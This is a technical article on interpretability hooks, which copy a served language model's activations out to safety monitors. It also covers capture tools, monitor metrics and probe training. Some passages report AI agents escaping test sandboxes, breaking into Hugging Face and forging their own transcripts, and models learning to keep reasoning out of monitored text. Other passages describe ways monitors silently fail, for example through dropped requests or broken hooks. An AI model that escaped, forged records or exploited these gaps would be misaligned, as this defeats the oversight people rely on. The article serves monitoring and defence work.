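# Interpretability hooks: exposing a model's internal states to outside monitors

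## Internal states and the layers of a deployed AI system

An interpretability hook is a point in a running AI model where software copies out the model's internal numbers so that a separate system can read them. A company that serves a model to the public can already log what users type and what the model writes back. A hook also exposes the calculation in between, mainly so that monitors can catch harmful behaviour while it happens.

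In programming, a hook is a place where outside code can attach to a program without a rewrite. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as the attempt to find out what models learn and why they act as they do, beyond looking at their outputs. Barez and colleagues classify watching a model's internals as "mechanistic monitoring", while Lindsey (2026), writing for the AI company Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, prefers "white-box monitoring". Here "interpretability hook" means only the point of capture and the code attached there, not the methods for interpreting the captured numbers, which have their own names.

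In a hypothetical case, a user at an online shop asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, to tidy the shop's login code. The session runs to 60,000 tokens (words and word fragments). About halfway through, after dozens of harmless edits, the user asks for a "diagnostic" function that sends every customer's password to an outside server. The shop and the company that runs the model would want a monitor to catch that request before the agent acts on it.

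### One token through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design from 2017. Following the token "password" from the user's request through the model shows what a hook captures.

In the first step, called embedding, the model looks the token up in a table to get a vector, an ordered list of perhaps 4,096 numbers. This vector doesn't yet depend on the surrounding words, so "password" gets the same vector in "password reset" as in "password theft".

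The vector then passes through a stack of layers, perhaps 32. Each layer has two parts. The attention part compares the token's vector with the vectors of earlier tokens and brings over information from those that seem relevant. The feed-forward part then works on the token's own vector. Both parts add their results to the vector they received, so that after layer *k* the vector is:

vector after layer *k* = vector after layer *k* − 1 + attention output + feed-forward output

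This running sum is the residual stream. Layers add to it rather than overwriting it, so what an early layer contributes stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into one score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts those scores into probabilities and picks the next token, which is fed back into the first layer, and the process repeats.

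An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token. The model computes new activations for every input, while its weights are fixed during training and stay the same across conversations. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector, the residual stream alone yields 131,072 numbers per token, none of which the user sees. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that activations hold rich information about a model's computations, but that a person cannot make sense of them as raw numbers.

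Attention in these models runs only backwards, so what a monitor can detect depends on which token's vector it checks. The vector for "password" can carry information from the 30,000 or so tokens before it, but nothing from the words after it. In the shop example, the damning phrase, "to an outside server", comes later in the sentence. A monitor that checked only the vector for "password" would miss that phrase, while the vector for "server" can reflect the whole request.

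### The layers around the model

A serving engine, such as the open-source programs vLLM and SGLang, runs a deployed model for many users at once. Tools called readers convert captured activations into a usable form, decision rules determine what to do with the result, and people oversee the whole system.

| Layer | What comes in | What goes out |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Tokens | Activations; scores for the next token |
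| Serving engine | Users' requests; scores for the next token | Tokens for the model; text for the user; copied activations for the readers |
| Readers | Copied activations | A score, a list of features or a description in words |
| Decision rules | The readers' output | An instruction: continue, stop, check again or call a person |
| Human overseers | Flagged cases, usually with the transcript | A judgement on the case; changes to the rules |

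The hook sits between one layer of the model and the next, where it copies the activation. The serving engine controls the model's computation, so the copy has to pass through the engine to reach an outside monitor. A hook can also change the activation, which researchers call steering, but a monitor needs only a copy.

Suppose the shop's agent has a hook after layer 20. At the word "server", the hook copies 4,096 numbers, which a reader reduces to a score of 0.93. This exceeds the rule's limit of 0.8, so the system holds the agent's next edit and opens a case for a reviewer. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the same two outcomes, automated safeguards or human review, for monitoring in general. By the time the case reaches the reviewer, the thousands of numbers have been reduced to one score and one alarm, so the reviewer depends on the transcript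 to work out what the alarm was about.

### Text monitors and activation monitors

Most monitoring today works on text. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one advanced AI agent review another. The reviewer may examine the other agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), or both (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

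In the shop example, a text monitor would receive the user's request, the agent's written reasoning and the proposed edit. It could explain that the new function sends passwords to a stranger, and a reviewer could check that explanation. It needs only the transcript, so the shop could use one even with a model it rents from another company. An activation monitor needs access to the running model, its developers have to fit it to that particular model, and its output is often just a number. However, it does not depend on what the agent writes down. That alone doesn't show how much the internals add to a complete transcript.

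In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The blog essay *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reviews the published investigations. The outside investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, worked from about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had looked into ways of faking or deleting those transcripts, and that about 7% of the ones it evaluated contained some successful forgery, all of it minor. METR's 91-page report does not contain the word "activation", and by the time of the investigation nobody could query the main model involved.

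This is at least as good a case for switching on existing monitors as it is for reading internals, the conclusion Henry draws. The chain-of-thought monitor that OpenAI now uses was not running at the time of the break-in. By OpenAI's own account, which Henry quotes, it would have alerted the security team more than a day earlier.

### Measuring how well a monitor works

A monitor usually gives each case a score, and an operator picks a threshold above which the monitor flags the case. At a given threshold, recall is the share of harmful cases the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. The table applies two thresholds to 10,000 imaginary coding sessions, 100 of them harmful.

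| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions flagged | 80 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 99 of 9,900 | 990 of 9,900 |
| Recall | 80% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 10% |
| Total alarms | 179 | 1,085 |

Lowering the threshold catches 15 more harmful sessions but produces 891 more false alarms. Even at the stricter setting, with a false positive rate of only 1%, more than half of the alarms are false, because harmless sessions are much more common than harmful ones.

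Researchers often use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare monitors without choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If two harmful sessions score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the harmful session scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that no operator would use, so two monitors with the same AUROC can have quite different recall at a false positive rate of 1%, which is closer to what an operator needs to know.

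### From diagnostic probes to live monitoring

People looked inside neural networks long before they thought of using internal states to guard them. Barez and colleagues trace the work back to the 1980s and early 1990s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can spread a concept over many units and Jeffrey Elman tracked the internal states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word. Around 2015, researchers who inspected single neurons by hand found some whose activity tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

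Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced a more systematic method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. At each layer of their image classifiers, they trained a separate small classifier, called a probe, to name the object in the picture from that layer's activations alone. The probe computes a weighted sum for each possible answer and turns the sums into probabilities. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the model. They kept the probes' training from changing the model, and a monitoring hook that only copies activations also leaves the model unchanged.

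On ResNet-50, a well-known image model, the probes' error rate fell at nearly every step, from 99% at the raw input to 31% at the last layer listed. No layer can add information about the picture that the layer before it lacked. Alain and Bengio explain the drop by saying that the layers rearrange the information into a form that a simple classifier can use. The choice of layer therefore matters when placing a hook, because a probe may fail at one layer even though the information is there.

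Alain and Bengio found that, in a small network for recognising handwritten digits, layers with random, untrained weights cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. A good probe score therefore does not prove that the model learned the probed property, let alone that it uses it.

Barez and colleagues report that between 2016 and 2019 researchers widely applied probes to language, testing for instance whether a layer's activations revealed parts of speech or sentence length. Open-source libraries such as TransformerLens later made it routine to attach hooks to language models in the laboratory. Live monitoring addresses much the same question as Alain and Bengio did, whether part of the model contains information about some factor, but the factor is now something like a harmful request. The answer must also come during the session, on text that nobody has labelled.

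Two leading research groups have since moved towards practical uses of this kind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on safety. In a passage that Henry quotes, they wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", meaning those of large models that act in complicated settings over long stretches of reasoning. The shop's coding agent is a small example of this. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

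### Why interest has grown

For a time, reading a model's written reasoning looked like the easier way to monitor it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and research groups, called it a unique opportunity because overseers could look for the intent to misbehave in plain language, but warned that the opportunity might be fragile. *Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI researchers first posted in December 2025, still found leading models "generally—but not perfectly—monitorable", and that monitors did better with the reasoning than with the actions alone.

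By the end of 2026, the outlook for chain-of-thought monitoring was worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two indirect measures of how readable a model's reasoning is: how well the model solves problems without writing anything down, and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. Better pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, made models better at solving problems without writing. Later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could increase their control over their written reasoning. OpenAI's researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models' chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models grow more capable.

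AISI reported a similar trend on December 2, 2026, from its tests of models before release. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

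AISI also told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected in roughly 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

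These results show a growing gap for monitors that read text, but they don't show how much of it activation monitors can fill. Lindsey, writing the day after AISI's report, still concludes from the same trend that it is more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly, because Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

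## Capturing activations inside a running model

Before a monitor can read activations, software has to copy the right vector and record whose request it came from. A researcher working alone with a small model can do this in a few lines of code. It is harder in serving engines, which save time by processing many users' requests in one calculation, merging neighbouring steps and reusing earlier results.

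### Where a hook can attach

Most monitors read the residual stream. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), which describes an open-source library for running probes on live models, calls it the standard place for probes. A hook can also copy what either of a layer's two parts, attention and feed-forward, adds to the stream. The feed-forward part is usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) in code and papers.

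A hook can also expose the inner workings of attention. The attention part consists of heads, small units that work side by side. For each token, a head uses three short vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones:

weight of token *s* for token *t* = softmax(query of *t* · key of *s* / √*d*)

In this formula, *d* is the length of the query, and softmax turns the results for all *s* into positive weights that add up to 1. The head uses these weights to average the values. In the shop example, a head working on the word "server" might put a large weight on "password", which would connect the two halves of the request. The full table of weights is called the attention pattern.

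| Capture point | What it contains | Amount for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | The running sum after a layer | One vector per layer |
| Attention output | What the attention part adds to the sum | One vector per layer |
| MLP output | What the feed-forward part adds to the sum | One vector per layer |
| Queries and keys | What the heads compare | Short vectors for the heads in each layer |
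| Attention pattern | The weight on every earlier token | One number per earlier token, for every head |
| Output scores | The model's scores for the next token | One number per word or fragment in the vocabulary |

A reader works only on activations from the point in the model for which it was trained. In *Language Model Security Modules*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) ran several readers inside vLLM. Their probes for Qwen3-4B read the input to the MLP of layer 24, but a ready-made sparse autoencoder for Gemma-3-4B needed the residual stream after layer 22, so they had to add a new capture point to use it.

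Researchers who don't know in advance where a behaviour will show up can attach hooks nearly everywhere. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) captured activations at 482 points in Llama 3.3 70B, six in each of its 80 layers plus two more, and trained a separate reader for each point. They found that the points where a behaviour was easiest to read were not always the points where changing the activations had the most effect, so monitoring and steering may require hooks in different places.

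### Forward hooks and their limits

Most of these models are written in PyTorch, a programming library in which models are built from nested modules. A layer is a module, and so are the attention part and the MLP inside it. A developer can register a function, called a "forward hook", on any module. PyTorch calls the hook with the module's input and output each time the module finishes its calculation. To monitor the shop's agent after layer 20, a developer would register a hook on that layer that copies its output.

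Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* that forward hooks cannot reach values that a module computes and uses up internally. In many models, for example, the attention module adds information about word order to its queries partway through its own code. A forward hook on that module captures its input and output vectors, but not the adjusted queries.

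Attention patterns present a different problem because a modern serving engine never holds a whole pattern in memory. For the shop's 60,000-token session, the pattern of a single head in one layer would be a table of 60,000 × 60,000 weights, which would take up 7.2 GB at 2 bytes per weight. Fused attention programs such as FlashAttention avoid storing this table by working through it in small blocks and keeping only running totals. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* notes that a hook cannot capture such a pattern unless developers change the attention program.

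The queries and keys still exist, so a monitor can recompute the attention weights it needs. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a plug-in for vLLM that does this. The plug-in can be used for Attention Tracker, a method that detects prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Attention Tracker measures how much weight selected heads give to the original instruction, and treats a low weight as a sign of attack. The example configuration saves only the last token's query, so at 60,000 tokens each head needs 60,000 weights instead of 3.6 billion.

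### When a hook copies the wrong vector

Fusion can also make a hook capture the wrong values while appearing to work. An engine fuses two steps by combining them into one operation on the GPU (the graphics processor that runs the model), which saves a trip to memory between them. Khatri found that vLLM's layers for Llama-type models leave their last addition to the next layer, which fuses it with one of its own steps. Each layer therefore returns two vectors, the MLP output and the residual stream before that output is added. The MLP output comes first and is named "hidden_states", which elsewhere usually means the residual stream, so a hook that takes the first vector expecting the residual stream gets the MLP output instead.

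Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, the residual stream before the last addition is (5, −2), and the MLP output is (0.5, 1). The residual stream after the layer should be (5.5, −1), but the naive hook copies (0.5, 1). A probe with weights 0.4 and 0.6 would score the correct vector 1.6 and the wrong one 0.8, so a monitor with a threshold of 1 would miss the case. The code wouldn't crash, because both vectors have the right length for the probe.

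Undercurrent adds the two vectors itself. It stores the sum in new memory because vLLM later overwrites both originals. If a layer returns anything in an unfamiliar form, Undercurrent stops with an error. To test the repair, Khatri ran two tiny models with random weights, only one of which defers the addition. Each model ran once in vLLM and once in Hugging Face Transformers, a library researchers commonly use to train probes. The vectors captured in the two runs had to agree at every token to within one part in a thousand. Capturing the MLP output by mistake would produce an error about as large as the vector.

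A similar mistake can happen at the last layer. Models rescale the final residual stream, a step called normalisation, before they compute the output scores. The vLLM documentation page *Hidden State Extraction* warns that vLLM's own capture feature saves the last layer's vectors without this step. A probe trained on normalised vectors would then receive numbers on a different scale. Comparing a few captured vectors with those from the training setup is a quick check for both mistakes.

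### Matching rows to requests

A serving engine usually works on several requests at once. Under continuous batching, the engine puts tokens from every active request into a single table for each step, with one row per token, and admits a new request as soon as another finishes. Each request starts with prefill, when the engine processes the prompt many tokens at once, often in several chunks. Decode follows, when the engine generates the answer one token per step. One table can hold rows from both phases, so a hook that copies it gets vectors without labels showing which request or phase each belongs to.

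Khatri's library recovers the names from the engine's schedule, which lists the active requests in order. For each request, the schedule gives the number of tokens already processed and the number in this step. The table below applies the method to three requests, counting rows and positions from 0.

| Request | Prompt length | Already processed | In this step | Rows | Positions in the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
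| A, writing its answer | 6 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| B, partway through its prompt | 10 | 4 | 4 | 1 to 4 | 4 to 7 |
| C, newly arrived | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 to 7 | 0 to 2 |

Each request gets one row for each of its tokens in the step, and its first row's position equals the number of the request's tokens already processed. Row 3 is B's third row, so its position is 4 + 2 = 6. A position at or beyond the prompt length belongs to the answer. Row 0 has position 8 and A's prompt has 6 tokens, so row 0 is the third token that the model wrote for A.

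If A then finishes, B moves up to rows 0 and 1 for the last two tokens of its prompt, and C takes row 2 for the first token of its answer. Row 0 now holds a different user's data, so a monitor that kept a running score for that row would add B's activations to A's history. The mapping therefore has to be rebuilt at every step.

Zhang and colleagues measured what happens when a monitor mixes up scores from different requests. They took a working monitor that updates its score after each generated token, then stored the scores by row instead of by request and stopped clearing them when new requests arrived. This changed 904 of 1,704 decisions, even though the probes and thresholds stayed the same. The altered system released 878 answers that the correct version had refused, all to prompts from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. They found no mix-ups in 37,488 runs with scores stored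 by request.

A smaller effect remains even with perfect bookkeeping. The GPU may add numbers in a slightly different order depending on which other requests share the batch, which changes the rounding. When Zhang and colleagues submitted every prompt twice, the two copies received different decisions in 0.8% to 6.3% of pairs. Some of these differences can come from the model writing different answers. vLLM has a slower mode in which results don't depend on the batch, and in that mode all 5,964 pairs matched.

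### When a hook never runs

During decode, the GPU runs a long series of very short operations, and starting them one by one takes a noticeable share of the time. Engines therefore use CUDA graphs, a feature of Nvidia's software that records the series once and replays it as a unit. *Foundry* (2026) explains that the engine runs the model once in a special mode while the software records every GPU operation and which operations depend on which.

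Replaying a CUDA graph runs no Python code, so an ordinary forward hook, which is written in Python, doesn't run during a replay and raises no error. Undercurrent avoids this by switching CUDA graphs off in vLLM, though this slows decoding. Another solution is to make the copying a GPU operation and attach it before recording the graph, so that every replay repeats it. Zhang and colleagues do this, and Ko and colleagues made it the default in version 1 of vLLM Hook.

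Zhang and colleagues also check that each activation was copied, because a broken hook could otherwise look like a period with no alarms. Their software records the current step number with each captured activation, and the reader compares it with the number it expects. An old number means the activation is left over from an earlier step. In 384 test requests, they removed the capture after startup, and the system detected the failure every time.

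Prefix caching causes another kind of gap. Engines keep the keys and values of prompts they have already processed. When the shop's agent takes its next turn, its prompt contains the whole conversation so far, but the engine computes only the new part, so the hook gets no activations for the earlier tokens. A monitor that averages over the whole session has to save its intermediate results from turn to turn, or its average will cover only the new tokens.

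Zhang and colleagues avoid the gap by reading the prompt only at its last token, which vLLM always computes. The vector at that token can carry information from everything before it, though a detail from 30,000 tokens earlier may be faint. Schmitt-Ulms explains in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that vLLM's own capture feature instead stores the captured vectors in the same kind of memory as the keys and values. The vectors remain available for as long as the cached prompt does, but they take up GPU memory that could have served more users.

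### How much data hooks produce

Llama 70B has 80 layers and a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide. At 2 bytes per number, capturing the stream after every layer gives:

8,192 × 80 × 2 bytes = 1.31 MB per token

The text of a token takes about 4 bytes. For the shop's 60,000-token session, the full capture takes 79 GB, and one layer takes about 1 GB. The table shows the data rate for a busy service that processes 20,000 tokens a second.

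| What the hooks copy | Per token | Per second | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of the residual stream | 16 KB | 0.33 GB | 28 TB |
| The residual stream after all 80 layers | 1.3 MB | 26 GB | 2.3 PB |
| All 482 points that Pettyjohn and colleagues used | 7.9 MB | 158 GB | 13.6 PB |

To leave the GPU, this data has to cross to the host, the computer that contains the GPU, usually over a PCIe link. A full-width fifth-generation link, as on Nvidia's H100, carries at most about 64 GB a second in each direction, and a fourth-generation link carries about half that. Real transfers are slower, and the engine also uses the link for other traffic.

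Copying one layer would use little of either link's capacity. Copying all 80 layers would use about 40% of the newer link and 80% of the older one, and copying all 482 points would need more than twice the newer link's capacity. A model of this size runs on several GPUs, so an operator could spread the copies over several links, but few operators would want to store petabytes a day for a monitor that needs one vector per token.

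The timing of activations matters as much as their volume, because prefill processes many tokens at once and so produces activations much faster than decode. A system that can export activations fast enough during decode may fall behind when several users submit long documents at the same time.

### DMI-Lib: exporting without stopping the model

Yu and colleagues at the University of Maryland presented DMI-Lib in May 2026 as a way to export activations while the model runs at nearly full speed. A developer inserts a small module called a HookPoint wherever a value should be copied, including in the middle of another module. This takes two lines of code, one to create the HookPoint and one to place it. The HookPoint passes its input on unchanged and starts a GPU copy operation that CUDA graphs can record.

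The copies then travel through two ring buffers. A ring buffer is a fixed stretch of memory that a program fills from start to end and then reuses from the start, provided that another program has emptied it in the meantime. After layer 20 of the shop's agent, the steps would be:

1. The GPU copies the activations into the payload ring, a reserved area of its own memory, and continues with layer 21.
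2. When the copy is complete, the GPU writes a 64-byte note into the meta ring, which the host can check cheaply. The note gives the location and length of the data and marks it as ready.
3. A program on the host watches the meta ring. Once enough data is waiting, it moves the batch across the link.
4. The host matches each piece with a label that it prepared before the step, giving the request, the range of tokens and the shape of the data.
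5. The host cuts the table into one piece per request and sends the pieces to a database.

The GPU never waits for the host in steps 1 and 2. It can copy the activations unlabeled because the host later adds labels showing whose they are.

A ring helps only with short bursts of data. If hooks produce 26 GB a second and the link drains 20, a 2 GB ring fills in a third of a second. DMI-Lib lets an operator switch off unneeded hooks, which removes their copying operations from the recorded graph. If data still arrives too fast, DMI-Lib follows a policy chosen by the operator. Under the default completeness policy, the model pauses while the ring empties. Under the best-effort policy, the model keeps running and DMI-Lib stops copying data for some requests, either the newest ones or those that don't match a pattern set by the operator.

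Both policies have drawbacks for a safety monitor. Waiting slows down every user. Dropping a request leaves it unmonitored, and an attacker might cause this deliberately by flooding the service. The pattern rule offers some protection because an operator could use it to capture activations only for the highest-risk accounts or tasks.

Khatri tested the same trade-off with a slow reader instead of a slow link. The reader took 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as the small model needed to write a token. When the library dropped the activations the reader couldn't keep up with, writing speed barely changed, but it lost about half of the 1,008 activations. When the library waited for the reader, it lost none, but the model's output fell by 53%. An operator therefore has to match the reader's speed to the model's, however fast the link is.

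A hook that only copies a value can still alter what the model computes. Without a hook, the engine may fuse the operations on either side of a capture point and keep the value between them at 32-bit precision. A hook there forces the engine to write the value to memory in the model's 16-bit format, which rounds 1.003 to 1. Yu and colleagues found that hooks at most capture points in Qwen3-0.6B, including the MLP outputs and the output scores, left the results identical to the last bit. Hooks on queries and keys changed the results slightly in the 16-bit format, but not when the whole model ran at 32 bits. Differences this small seldom matter to users, but they mean that a monitored run may not match an unmonitored one word for word.

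Yu and colleagues measured the overhead on three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, using an H100 and 500 requests from each of two collections of real chatbot conversations. In offline processing with seven hooks in every layer, DMI-Lib added 0.4% to 6.8% overhead, compared with 34% to 60% for PyTorch forward hooks and 54% to 71% for NNsight, a research library for reading and changing a model's internals. In live serving with vLLM, copying the residual stream of every layer added about 6% on average under moderate load. For Llama 3.1 8B, the time per generated token rose from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds.

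Most of the gain comes from keeping CUDA graphs. When Yu and colleagues replaced the ring buffers with Python code, the overhead on a decoding step rose from 5% to 64%, nearly all of it from slower computation rather than from moving data. Reserving 2 GB of memory for the ring reduced the number of requests a compiled 14-billion-parameter model could serve at once from 124 to 116.

The system did worse in an overload test, in which Yu and colleagues gave it only prompts to process and switched on all 325 hooks. These included hooks for attention patterns, which required turning off fused attention. The overhead was 575% to 726%, so the work took about seven or eight times as long as it did without capture. PyTorch hooks had an overhead of 807%, which is not much worse, because the copying method hardly matters once the link is full. Larger rings only delayed the slowdown, but dropping some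 of the requests cut the overhead from 692% to 56%.

Even a small set of hooks added 13% to 32% overhead in this prompt-only setting. That range may be a better guide for the shop than the headline figures, which came from conversations with prompts averaging 211 to 247 tokens and longer answers. A coding agent reads whole files and often writes only a few lines.

DMI-Lib is also unfinished as a monitoring tool. ProjectDMX's *DMI*, the project's home page, describes it as a research preview for three model families and lists as future work the streaming connection that online monitors would need.

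### Models spread over several GPUs

The largest models don't fit on one GPU. In tensor parallelism, the most common way to divide them, each GPU holds a slice of every layer's weights and computes part of the result, and the GPUs then add the parts together. Suppose one GPU computes (2, −1) as its part of an MLP's output and another computes (1, 4). The full output is their sum, (3, 3), which both GPUs add to their own copy of the residual stream. A hook placed before the sum copies only one GPU's part, which is unrecognisable as the MLP output. After the sum, every GPU holds the same complete vector, so copying it from more than one wastes bandwidth.

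The AI company Goodfire modified SGLang to capture activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model split over eight GPUs. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains that its engineers placed the hook just after the GPUs' partial results are summed, so they never had to assemble fragments. They wanted training data for a sparse autoencoder and could use existing text, so they ran only the fast prefill phase. They did not use CUDA graphs, since these help mainly in decode. A staging area on the GPU and a separate copying program kept the model from waiting, much as in DMI-Lib. One eight-GPU machine captured 14,000 tokens a second, and ten could process 3 billion tokens in six hours. The activations from a single layer took up about 33 TB after compression.

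*vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in from AISI, also captures the residual stream after the sum, and copies it from only one GPU in each group. It works on models split across several machines. With 16 GPUs, it took under four and a half minutes to run three lie-detecting probes on 371 samples from Kimi K2.5, another trillion-parameter model. In a test on one GPU, capturing one layer of a 30-billion-parameter model made vLLM about 20% slower. The plug-in was still about 11 times as fast as the version of NNsight then available for vLLM. A newer version of NNsight matched it on one GPU but took 1.9 times as long on four. AISI ran these comparisons on the cluster it had tuned vLLM-Lens for, and says this may have biased the results.

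DMI-Lib gives every GPU its own pair of rings and tags each record with the part of the model it came from, so that a program can join the pieces later. The overhead was 1.7% to 3.3% on two and four GPUs. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) instead keeps the activations in GPU memory until the answer is complete. For a model of Llama 70B's size, 1,500 tokens take up 1.97 GB per type of activation. This method suits a researcher who studies one answer at a time, but a server with a hundred users would run out of memory.

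### Choosing a capture tool

Ko and colleagues at IBM designed vLLM Hook so that developers can use a configuration file to list the layers, heads and token positions to capture. A "worker" inside vLLM copies the data, and an "analyzer" turns the saved numbers into a score. When Yu and colleagues tested an earlier version with one request arriving per second, users waited 152 to 252 milliseconds for the first token, compared with 12 to 34 without hooks, because every hook stopped the model to send its data to the host. Version 1, released in November 2026, records the capture in CUDA graphs instead, so those figures no longer describe the current tool.

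vLLM's built-in feature grew out of a different need, the training of small draft models that speed up a large one by guessing its next tokens. It saves vectors for the prompt only. A monitor built on it could judge the shop user's request but not the code that the agent writes in reply. At its introduction it also made the engine wait while it wrote each file to disk. ProjectDMX, which develops the competing DMI-Lib, counted 37 captured tables per request from Qwen3-4B with vLLM's feature and about 438 per pass through the model with its own.

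| Tool | What it captures | How it attaches | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib | Nearly any value, for prompt and answer | GPU operation inside CUDA graphs | 0.4–6.8% offline, about 6% in serving |
| vLLM Hook v1 | Residual stream, queries and keys | GPU operation inside CUDA graphs | Small, according to Ko and colleagues |
| NNsight | Nearly any value | Python code that traces the model | 54–71% in an offline test; newer versions are faster |
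| vLLM-Lens | Residual stream | PyTorch hooks in vLLM | About 20% for one layer |
| vLLM's own feature | Residual stream, for the prompt only | Stand-in for a draft model | Waits for writes to disk |
| Undercurrent | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | PyTorch hooks, without CUDA graphs | Too small to measure for a small model on a laptop |

The percentages come from different models, machines and numbers of hooks, so they can't be used to rank the tools. NNsight's flexibility may be worth the lost speed when exploring a model, but a tool that has to switch off CUDA graphs is at a disadvantage in a service with paying users.

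### Exporting activations or reading them on the GPU

All these export tools move whole vectors, but a monitor often needs only a score. A probe reduces the 8,192 numbers for each token to one. If the probe runs on the GPU, where the hook makes its copy, only 4 bytes per token cross the link instead of 16,384. At 20,000 tokens a second, that is 80 KB per second instead of 0.33 GB.

Zhang and colleagues compared running the reader on the GPU with running it on the host, using vLLM on an H100. With the reader on the GPU and the capture inside CUDA graphs, throughput stayed at or above 96% of normal for every reader they tried. One of these readers, a transcoder for Qwen3-4B, can express an activation in terms of 163,840 features, but the GPU computed only the 15 that the rules used. Running the same rules on the host reduced throughput to 22% of normal when 128 requests ran together, because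 the GPU stopped to transfer each value. A Python hook, which requires switching off CUDA graphs, reduced throughput to between 35% and 49% of normal.

The relative overhead also shrinks as models grow, since the reader does about the same amount of work while the model does more. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters kept about 99% of their throughput with a probe-based monitor running. These results apply to models that fit on one GPU, because the software doesn't yet support tensor parallelism.

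A small reader that has to score every token should therefore run on the model's GPU, particularly if it needs to stop an answer before the user sees it. Exporting activations makes sense when people need the vectors themselves, such as to train a new probe or sparse autoencoder. It also suits readers too large to share the model's GPU, such as activation decoders, which are themselves language models. One layer's activations for a few thousand tokens are easy to move, so an operator could run a probe on every session and export activations only from the sessions it flags.

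Operators often don't need to save activations. Because the weights stay fixed, running a saved transcript through the same model again reproduces the activations, apart from small rounding differences. At the speed Goodfire reached, one machine could rerun the shop's 60,000-token session in about four seconds. This works only if the operator has kept both the complete transcript and the model. After the Hugging Face break-in, some transcripts contained forgeries and nobody could query the main model any longer, so activations that no hook had saved could not be recovered.

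## Probes that score activations

A probe scores each activation that a hook copies for one property, such as whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. Probes are the simplest way to read activations, and several AI companies now run them on live traffic. A long session produces thousands of token scores, so a probe needs a way to combine them into one decision. The probe's accuracy depends heavily on that method and on how precisely the training labels mark the harmful passages.

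### Training on labelled text

To train a probe, a developer collects texts that people or another AI model has labelled harmful or harmless. The developer runs each text through the model to be monitored, saves the activations from one layer, and adjusts the probe until its scores match the labels.

The most common design is the linear probe, which adds a constant *b* to a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation *x*. A standard formula then turns this score into a probability *p* that the text is harmful:

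score = *w* · *x* + *b*

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of 3 gives 95%. Training looks for the weights that make the cross-entropy loss as small as possible. For one example, the loss is:

loss = −ln(*p*) if the label is "harmful", or −ln(1 − *p*) if it is "harmless"

The loss is close to 0 when the probe is confident and right, and it grows without limit as the probe becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

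The earlier example probe, with weights 0.4 and 0.6 and no constant, scored the vector (5.5, −1) at 1.6, so *p* is 0.83. The loss is 0.18 if the text is harmful and 1.78 if it is harmless. In the harmless case, a small training step changes the weights to about 0.354 and 0.608, which lowers the score to 1.34. Training repeats such steps over the whole collection until the loss stops falling.

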